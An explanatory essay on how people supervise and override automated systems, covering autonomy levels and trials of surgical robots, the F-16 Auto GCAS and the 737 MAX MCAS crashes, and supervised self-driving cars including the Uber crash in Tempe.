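In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scale, starting at 1, to classify 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared, or cleared again with new features, from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | How the surgeon and robot divide the work | Robots cleared |
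|---|---|---|
| 0 | The surgeon makes every movement | Not on Lee's scale |
| 1 | The surgeon has continuous control, with some help from the robot | 42 |
| 2 | The robot does a specific task after the surgeon starts it | 4 |
| 3 | The robot produces a plan, and the surgeon chooses or approves it | 3 |
| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5 | The robot does the whole operation without a person | 0 |

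Of the three robots at Level 3, one mills bone for joint replacements, one positions needles for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. The bone-milling robot, TSolution One, divides the work differently from Mako. It plans the cut for the individual patient, then mills the bone itself while the surgeon watches. Bone suits this approach because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, whereas intestines stretch, slide and move with every breath.

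The levels are less firm than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 1, while Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, call it the best-known example of Level 0. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the lasers carry out a programmed sequence after the surgeon sets it up. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it says none of the systems it has cleared has any autonomy, but that description doesn't easily fit a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

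A higher level doesn't always mean more danger, either. A Level 3 robot that damages a hair follicle does less harm than a Level 1 robot that tears an artery, and Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure. They are more worried about how robots reach the market. Forty-four of the 49 robots came through a route that requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so a series of small changes can add up to a very different machine. Only 19 of the robots had clinical test data, though these included all three at Level 3.

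### Sewing intestines with STAR

Saeidi and colleagues wanted to automate a harder job, joining two ends of intestine (an anastomosis). The stitches have to be close and even enough to prevent leaks. Their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had one arm with a motorised suturing tool and another with a camera that tracked fluorescent markers on the tissue.

STAR waited for a pause in the breathing cycle, measured the tissue's shape and produced two stitching plans. The operator chose one. The robot then placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulled the stitch tight and measured the tissue again. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm, the software prompted the operator to start a new plan. When a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position slightly and had the robot repeat the stitch.

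The group first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial intestines that moved as if the patient were breathing. STAR joined five samples, while the surgeons joined four with a da Vinci and four with ordinary keyhole instruments.

| | STAR | Surgeon with da Vinci | Surgeon with ordinary instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Average gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 1.58 mm | 2.28 mm |
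| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.80 mm | 0.65 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 min | 32 min | 51 min |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR was more consistent than the surgeons, and the gaps between its stitches did vary less relative to their average size. In millimetres, however, the gaps between the da Vinci stitches varied less, and they were also much smaller. STAR's target gap was 3 mm, while the surgeons were told to sew as they would in a patient. STAR's clearer advantage is that it needed fewer attempts, since each extra puncture damages tissue.

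The group then used STAR to operate on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand for comparison. For safety, the operator did more than in the first test, including approving each firing of the needle. STAR placed 66% of its 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, compared with 57% of the surgeon's 21. STAR's rate on artificial tissue was 83%. The robot took 62 minutes on average, including 8.5 minutes for planning and 10 for supervision, while the surgeon took about 26.

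All the pigs survived the planned week, and their wounds healed similarly. When the researchers then tested the joins under pressure, the surgeon's join and two of STAR's held up to the test's limit of 1.2 psi. STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. With only one pig for comparison, we can't tell whether those failures were due to chance, but they make the paper's claim that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks seem overstated.

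### A robot that takes corrections in words

STAR followed procedures that engineers had written for one job. *SRT-H* (2025), by Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions, describes a robot that learned by imitating people. The robot used da Vinci hardware for the middle part of a gallbladder removal, clipping the bile duct and an artery and cutting between the clips. The researchers divided this work into 17 steps.

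Long sequences are difficult because errors accumulate. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). The group therefore trained the robot both to avoid mistakes and to recover from them. Some of the roughly 18,000 demonstrations deliberately began with the robot out of position, such as after a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

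In the system described in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a planner sends instructions in ordinary language to a lower layer that moves the robot. Every three seconds, the planner uses the five latest camera images to choose the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and to assess whether the robot needs correcting. If it does, the planner sends a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", instead of the task. The lower layer turns each instruction into about two seconds of movement.

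Because the lower layer already takes sentences about small movements as input, a surgeon can intervene simply by saying one, without touching the controls. ZME Science reports that people could override the robot by voice or touchscreen. A spoken correction is too slow to stop a slip, but it works well when a gripper is heading a few millimetres to one side. The robot then continues the task, which avoids much of the trouble with handing control back that NASA's researchers described in 1997.

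The group tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each without anyone correcting it, although people loaded clips and changed its tools. It corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one.

The planner chose the right correction only 70% of the time. This was good enough because a wrong nudge usually does no harm and the planner can choose again three seconds later, but cutting the wrong tube can't be undone. Even with eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The removed organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky to fit through keyhole openings.

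### Living animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues tested a learned system in live animals in 2026. They fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They then tested the system on four other rabbits, using a two-armed robot. To their knowledge, no learned program had previously activated an electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with electric current, in a living animal.

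In each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The robot completed three of the four operations, working for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward pose and the safety software stopped it as the robot took control, so people finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

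Those few key presses mattered because the group's software for recognising the phase from the camera matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time during the operations. In an earlier simulation, using a similar program instead of the correct phase cut the rate of successful approaches from 81% to 25%. The robot could make the movements but couldn't reliably identify the phase, which is easy for a surgeon. A better phase detector might remove the need for this help. Four short operations on one day can't show how the system would perform during a bleed or with unusual anatomy.

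Other work in 2026 kept the surgeon in direct control. In July, surgeons at UC San Diego removed gallbladders from live pigs by teleoperating humanoid robots. The new element was the robot's shape, though ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) presents the surgeries as a possible breakthrough for hospitals.

### Approving a step instead of making it

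A supervising surgeon has to notice a mistake before they can stop it. The controller in the rabbit experiment allowed speeds of up to 50 mm/s. At that speed, an instrument travels 25 mm in the half-second or so an alert person might need to react. At 5 mm/s, it travels 2.5 mm. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team ran SRT-H slowly so that people could intervene. It was about 41% slower than the one surgeon it was compared with.

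There are other remedies besides slowing down. STAR's operator approved each needle firing in the pigs beforehand, which removed the time pressure from the step that pierces tissue. The rabbit robot's software checked several conditions before it turned on the current, including that the cutting jaw was closed. Software checks like these are faster than any surgeon, but they catch only errors that someone anticipated.

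Supervising a robot could also weaken the surgical skill that supervision depends on. Suppose a surgeon clips and cuts 200 gallbladders a year, and a robot starts doing 95% of them. The surgeon now does ten, and they are likely to be the hardest ones. STAR already shows this pattern on artificial tissue, where 12 of its 20 missed stitches were in the awkward corners, so the operator had to help mostly where sewing was hardest. Trainees would have a worse problem, because they learn on the routine cases that a robot would take first. These arguments are based on how people learn. So few autonomous surgical robots are in use that good measurements of their effect on surgeons' skill may be years away. Hospitals could require surgeons to do a share of routine cases by hand or to practise on simulators, though both would use up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

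Responsibility is already a problem with the robots on sale. The FDA regards surgeons as directly controlling these devices, which makes them entirely responsible for safety. Lee and colleagues point out that Level 2 and 3 robots keep this arrangement because the surgeon reviews and approves what the robot will do. That is reasonable when the surgeon can judge the plan, as with a bone cut drawn on a scan, but much less so when a learned program decides its movements a second or two ahead and the surgeon has nothing to inspect beforehand. The surgeon would then be responsible for movements they didn't make and couldn't have checked, a difficulty that drivers of partly automated cars already face.

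Lee and colleagues think this arrangement may not be enough for more autonomous robots. Regulators might put Level 4 and 5 machines in the FDA's highest risk class, which would bring stricter testing but could shut out smaller companies. A robot that makes medical decisions might also count as practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA. King's College London, reporting on a paper about AI in surgery, says surgeons should remain the primary decision-makers and that liability needs to be clear.

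### The case for automating more

Saeidi and colleagues argue that a patient's result shouldn't depend on which surgeon is on duty or what sort of day that surgeon is having. Their figures partly support this. Surgeons using ordinary instruments took 51 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 33 minutes, while STAR's standard deviation was 3 minutes. A hospital can plan around a robot this consistent, and can improve every later operation by improving one program. But an error in a shared program could harm patients in many hospitals before anyone saw the pattern.

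The other main argument is that there aren't enough surgeons. *ImitateCholec*, a public collection of recordings for training gallbladder robots, cites a growing global shortage. Krieger expects each surgeon's caseload to double within ten years as populations age. He thinks a tired surgeon could do better late in the day by watching a robot do some of the steps. He also says a surgeon should always supervise.

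If so, automation will save effort sooner than it saves time. Suppose a robot does 20 minutes of the surgeon's work in an hour-long operation, but 41% more slowly. The surgeon watching it is then busy for 68 minutes instead of 60. For surgeons to treat more patients, robots have to become faster, or one surgeon has to supervise several operations at once and react more slowly in each. Cost is another obstacle. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) notes that automated surgery has the same high prices, disposable instruments and service charges as present robots, which poorer hospitals with few surgeons can least afford.

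Krieger expects smaller jobs, such as suction and holding tissue, to be automated first, and says the FDA has already approved a camera that follows the operation by itself. A badly aimed camera is easy to correct and doesn't cut tissue. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera throughout complete operations on live subjects. The view was better and the reported workload was lower than when a person held the camera.

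Another small job is following the thread while a surgeon sews. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated general-purpose imitation learning on this job and concluded that such help is feasible. But a robot that does it badly can interrupt the surgeon, who might have to put down an instrument to free a tangled thread.

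## Aircraft systems that overrule the pilot for a few seconds

Some aircraft have software that can move the controls against the pilot's command or start a manoeuvre without one, whereas the software walls used in robotic surgery only hold back the surgeon's hand. The US Air Force credits one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, with saving about a dozen pilots. Another, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

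### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some lose their sense of direction in cloud or darkness, some concentrate too hard on a target, and some faint in a tight turn. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Air Force Times (2018) reported on a fatal crash in which an F-16 pilot blacked out for about five seconds and began to recover about a second before impact.

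In May 2016, a student pilot fainted over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds (1,000 feet is about 300 m). A recorded voice in the cockpit called "pull up", and the student's instructor shouted over the radio from another jet. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

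The software does this with a digital map of ground heights and a model of how the aircraft flies. Skoog's 2009 NASA slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describe the steps. The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. It scans the map around that path and keeps the highest point in each band of distance to form a simple outline of the ground ahead. The software does nothing as long as the recovery path clears this outline by a set margin. When the path no longer does, the software starts a form of traded control in which an autopilot takes over, flies the recovery and gives control back once the aircraft is on a course that misses the ground.

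Because the software checks the recovery path, a pilot can dive steeply at a hillside without setting it off, provided there is still room to pull out. At a constant speed v, pulling out of a dive at an angle γ uses up a height of

h = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where n is the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity. For a jet diving at 45° and 800 feet per second (about 475 knots), a 5 g pull takes about 1,400 feet. The jet is also losing 566 feet of height every second, so a one-second roll to wings level brings the total to about 1,970 feet. Below that height, the jet is still in the air but this manoeuvre can no longer save it.

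To decide how close to that point the system should let the aircraft get, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. Engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare doesn't count as a nuisance, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the example, 1.5 seconds is about another 850 feet.

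### Why avoiding collisions ranks last

Skoog lists three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system can't prevent any if pilots turn it off. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do this.

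Emergencies are so rare that even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a fleet had one emergency every 100,000 flying hours and the software pulled up by mistake once every 1,000 hours, pilots would experience 100 false recoveries for each real one.

"Do no harm" means that the system switches itself off when its data is unreliable. If it had a false reading of which way is up, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues list other times when it must not act, including landing, refuelling in the air and flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The pilot is unprotected during each of these exceptions. To avoid getting in the way, the system also has a setting with smaller margins for low flying, and an off switch.

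Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on few nuisance activations, familiar manoeuvres and training. The system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, as pilots are already taught to do.

The developers changed their minds about whether the pilot or the autopilot should prevail during a recovery. Pilots insist on final authority over their aircraft, so an early test version always let them override the autopilot. But a disoriented pilot is quite likely to push the wrong way, and according to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, testing showed that even a slight push in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

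The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list still allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery. This is consistent with the test results if interrupting takes a deliberate action, not just a twitch of the stick. Popular Science describes two blackouts over Nevada in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it. Edwards Air Force Base says pilots can also start a recovery by hand, which is useful for someone who knows they are disoriented.

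### Counting the saves and the misses

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives the most recent figure, 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

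Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious and the jet was seconds from the ground, but not when the pilot might have pulled up in time. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin's developers consider only one definite. The total is therefore 15 aircraft by the Safety Center's standard and 13 by the developers'. These counts don't show how often the system interrupts a pilot who is in no danger. Edwards says engineers adjusted the predictions, margins and recoveries after 2010 partly to reduce such nuisance activations.

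The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s have had no crashes of this type since the system was installed more than eight years earlier. That can only be true of jets with the system, because in December 2020 an F-16 without it crashed in a Michigan forest at night, killing its disoriented pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) reconstructed the dive. At one point the jet was at 7,500 feet, in a 45° dive at 550 knots, and could have recovered within about 2,000 feet if the pilot had immediately pulled 7 g. He pulled an estimated 4 g at most, which would have required 3,500 to 4,000 feet, and the dive kept getting steeper.

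The jet had a ground-proximity warning, but it relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage, which couldn't measure height at such extreme angles. The investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no warning from it.

Auto GCAS might not have saved this pilot. The GPS had stopped tracking satellites, and the pilot was realigning the navigation system in flight, which can make the jet's attitude readings unreliable. Under the "do no harm" rule, Auto GCAS might well have switched itself off. In a similar case, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a partial electrical failure just after take-off disabled both the navigation system and Auto GCAS on an F-16 that crashed in South Korea. A system that shuts down when its data are doubtful will sometimes be unavailable when the same bad data confuse the pilot.

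### MCAS, and a nose that kept dropping

MCAS, a piece of software, had the more modest purpose of making the 737 MAX's control forces meet certification rules. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose is very high, the engine housings produce extra lift, and the pilot needs less force than the rules require to raise the nose further. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It did this when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots had not been told about MCAS, but they still had the control column, so this was a form of shared control.

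One activation moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control columns. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its 2019 final report that the left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. In response to the false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected too little, and the aircraft dived.

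A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and flew on to Jakarta. So pilots could survive the fault without knowing its cause, but that was a lot to expect of a crew.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The reading from its left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, and this crew cut the power to the tail motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail's manual wheel against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

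Ethiopia's accident investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report neglected the crew's handling of the aircraft, especially its speed. The objection has some force because the engines stayed at take-off power, but the design was still at fault because one bad sensor started the whole sequence.

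Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests left out the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to this.

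### What the redesign changed

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with new software, manuals and training. The redesign made MCAS more like Auto GCAS in several ways.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | The recovery path is about to meet the ground | One sensor shows a high angle | Both sensors show a high angle |
| How long it acts | Until the path is clear | About nine seconds, repeated while the reading stays high | Once each time the angle becomes high |
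| What it does with doubtful data | Switches itself off | Carries on | Switches itself off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| What pilots know | Training, and a signal when it starts and stops | Nothing in the manuals before the first crash | Manuals, simulator training and a warning when the sensors disagree |
| What pilots can do | Interrupt it or turn it off | Reverse it for a few seconds, or cut the power to the tail motor | Also overcome it by pulling on the column |

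Comparing two sensors makes false activations much rarer. If each sensor reads falsely high once every 100,000 hours, a system that relies on one sensor will misfire at that rate, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. If both have to fail in the same hour, the rate falls to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹ that Hobbs and colleagues give for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but ice or a careless repair shop could affect both sensors.

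When its two sensors disagree, the new MCAS can't determine which is wrong, so it shuts off. That is acceptable because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without it. The European regulator also got Boeing to agree to develop a third reading, calculated from other data.

Telling pilots about the system was necessary, but the Ethiopian crew's experience suggests it wasn't enough. Limiting how far the system can move the controls probably matters more. The pilot could in principle always overrule the original MCAS, but it could undo each correction five seconds later, for as long as the sensor was wrong. Pilots naturally pull back on the column when the nose drops. On a 737, this stops other automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS.

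There is a stronger case for letting Auto GCAS overrule the pilot for a few seconds, because the pilot may be unconscious and the right manoeuvre is nearly always the same. Such a system would be harder to design for airliners. The FAA VAIL Project notes that large transport aircraft can't climb like fighters, so their software also has to consider climbing turns to the left and right. Military use is growing. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to two more types of aircraft, and in December 2026 the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a contract for a similar system on Israel's F-16s.

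Engineers are also working on software that changes the pilot's command when the aircraft nears a safety limit, by the smallest amount that keeps it out of danger. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work to put this method on an experimental F-16. Hobbs and colleagues expect such methods to give smoother control but require more computing. A small correction may be harder for the pilot to recognise than a sudden roll and a 5 g pull, so the pilot will need some other signal that the software is acting.

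## Cars that drive while a person watches

Auto GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot and takes control for a few seconds in an emergency. Most cars with automated driving divide the work the other way round. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the person watches and has to step in when the car makes a mistake.

### Who has which duty

People usually describe these cars using the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, defines each level by what the car and the person have to do.

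| Level | What the car does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help, if anything | Drive |
| 1 | Either steers or controls the speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the car at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving under stated conditions | Take over when the car asks, or when something obviously breaks |
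| 4 | Does all the driving under stated conditions, and reaches a safe state by itself if it can't go on | Nothing |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could drive | Nothing |

Suppose a lorry has spilled its load across a motorway. A Level 2 car may not detect the load at all, so the driver has to see it and brake without a warning from the car. In a Level 3 car the person may be reading, so the car has to detect that it is reaching its limits and alert the person early enough for them to take over. In a Level 4 car the person may be asleep, because the car itself has to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. Level 3 cars are designed to rely on the person responding, though some will stop in their lane if nobody does.

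Level 2 is therefore a form of supervisory control, and Level 3 a form of traded control. Level 4 is full autonomy within stated conditions. A Level 4 car may delay giving control back to a passenger who asks for it, whereas Level 2 and 3 cars have to give it back immediately.

The manufacturer decides a system's level by what it requires of the person, not by how skilled the system is. A driverless airport shuttle on a closed track is at Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can take a car across a city, but it is at Level 2 because Tesla requires the driver to supervise it. That duty stays the same even if the driver neglects it, so someone who falls asleep in a Level 2 car is still the driver.

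### The ironies of automation

Whether people can carry out the Level 2 duty is an old question. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered it for factories and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to deal with the hardest moments after hours of doing very little.

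Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. The takeover comes just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the situation. A driver may have only three seconds to get one, while some of the plant operators Bainbridge described came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the process was doing.

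Attention is another problem. Bainbridge concluded from earlier experiments that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. She found faults in several remedies. Operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Adding faults to keep people alert would make them distrust the machine. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

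Her argument implies that improving a car's software can reduce crashes less than expected, or even increase them. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver, who sees these mistakes often, misses one in 1,000. It crashes once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the software 100 times better, so it makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, which is most of a year's driving for many people. If the driver now misses one mistake in 20, the car crashes every 200,000 miles, only half as often as before. If the driver misses one in five, it crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before the improvement.

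These figures are invented, and the result depends on how quickly the driver's attention falls as the car improves. With good enough software, crashes become rare even if the driver never looks up. The danger is greatest in between, when the car drives well enough that people stop watching but still makes mistakes they need to catch.

### How well people watch, and how fast they take over

The half-hour limit goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the lapses of British radar operators in the 1940s. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

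Drivers may lose attention sooner than that. The 2017 experiment *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* put 20 people in a simulator for six drives of five to six minutes each, half of them with the car steering and controlling its speed. Participants listened for occasional odd tones while researchers recorded their brain activity. A brain response associated with attention was weaker when the car was driving. The drives were too short for tiredness to fully explain the difference, though a weaker response to a tone doesn't show that someone would miss a lorry. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) call this state of having too little to do "underload".

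People supervising a car that drives itself may fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo reported a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people hit the obstacle even though they had been looking at it, and they seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

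In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average times that drivers took to resume control, from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, after an alert that began a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already practised a takeover. Holding a phone or looking at something else slowed them down. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

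Drivers also tend to take longer to respond when they have more time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that they took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers about 88 metres in 3.04 seconds.

Average takeover times make Level 3 look easier than it is. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that the slowest drivers cause the collisions. Suppose a car gives seven seconds' notice and one driver in 200 takes longer. If 100,000 cars each ask for help 50 times a year, 25,000 takeovers a year will come too late.

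Drivers can take over quickly but badly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering and to moderately more crashes. Urgent situations probably explain some of this link, since they require drivers to act both quickly and forcefully. The review also found that takeover times were 64.7% shorter when drivers got an alert. At Level 2 there may be no alert, because the car often doesn't detect its own mistakes.

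### Why Google gave up on supervised driving

Google encountered these problems in its own cars. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when Waymo was still Google's car project, describes tests that began in autumn 2012. Employees from outside the team used self-driving Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was filming them.

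They liked the cars, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But they soon stopped paying attention. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) mentions others putting on make-up. Business Insider reports that one employee fell asleep at about 55 mph. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company dropped the feature a couple of days after the nap.

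Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged but decided to build cars that need no driver. It suspected that getting bored people to pay attention was about as hard as getting a car to drive itself, and it also wanted to serve people who can't drive. It cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds. A car going 65 mph travels almost 500 metres in that time.

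One of the best arguments for full autonomy is that an attentive person and a good machine may be safer together than either alone, but a good machine makes the person inattentive. Skipping the stage where a person watches the machine drive then looks safer than improving it gradually. This argument doesn't depend on machines being better drivers than people.

The argument is stronger than Google's evidence for it. The company has described a few alarming cases from a small group of volunteers, without saying how often people looked away or whether they had any near misses. Cars can now track a driver's eyes with a camera and sound an alarm if the driver looks away for a few seconds. Google's volunteers apparently didn't have this system. Google's test drivers, who were trained and whose job was to watch the car, did much better. Fortune (2016) reports that they took an average of 0.84 seconds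 to respond on the 272 occasions when the car signalled them to take over because of a fault.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. A trained employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

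| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
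| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that hadn't moved, although she was steadily crossing the road. The software also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

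The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard while the driver took over, but it gave her no signal. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would slow down gently and sound an alert, which in this case came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber hadn't programmed the car to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

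When the delay began, the car was going 43 mph and had about 22 metres left before it hit her. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at well below the actual 39 mph. Even without the delay, Uber's limits on braking would have kept the car from slowing that much. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds.

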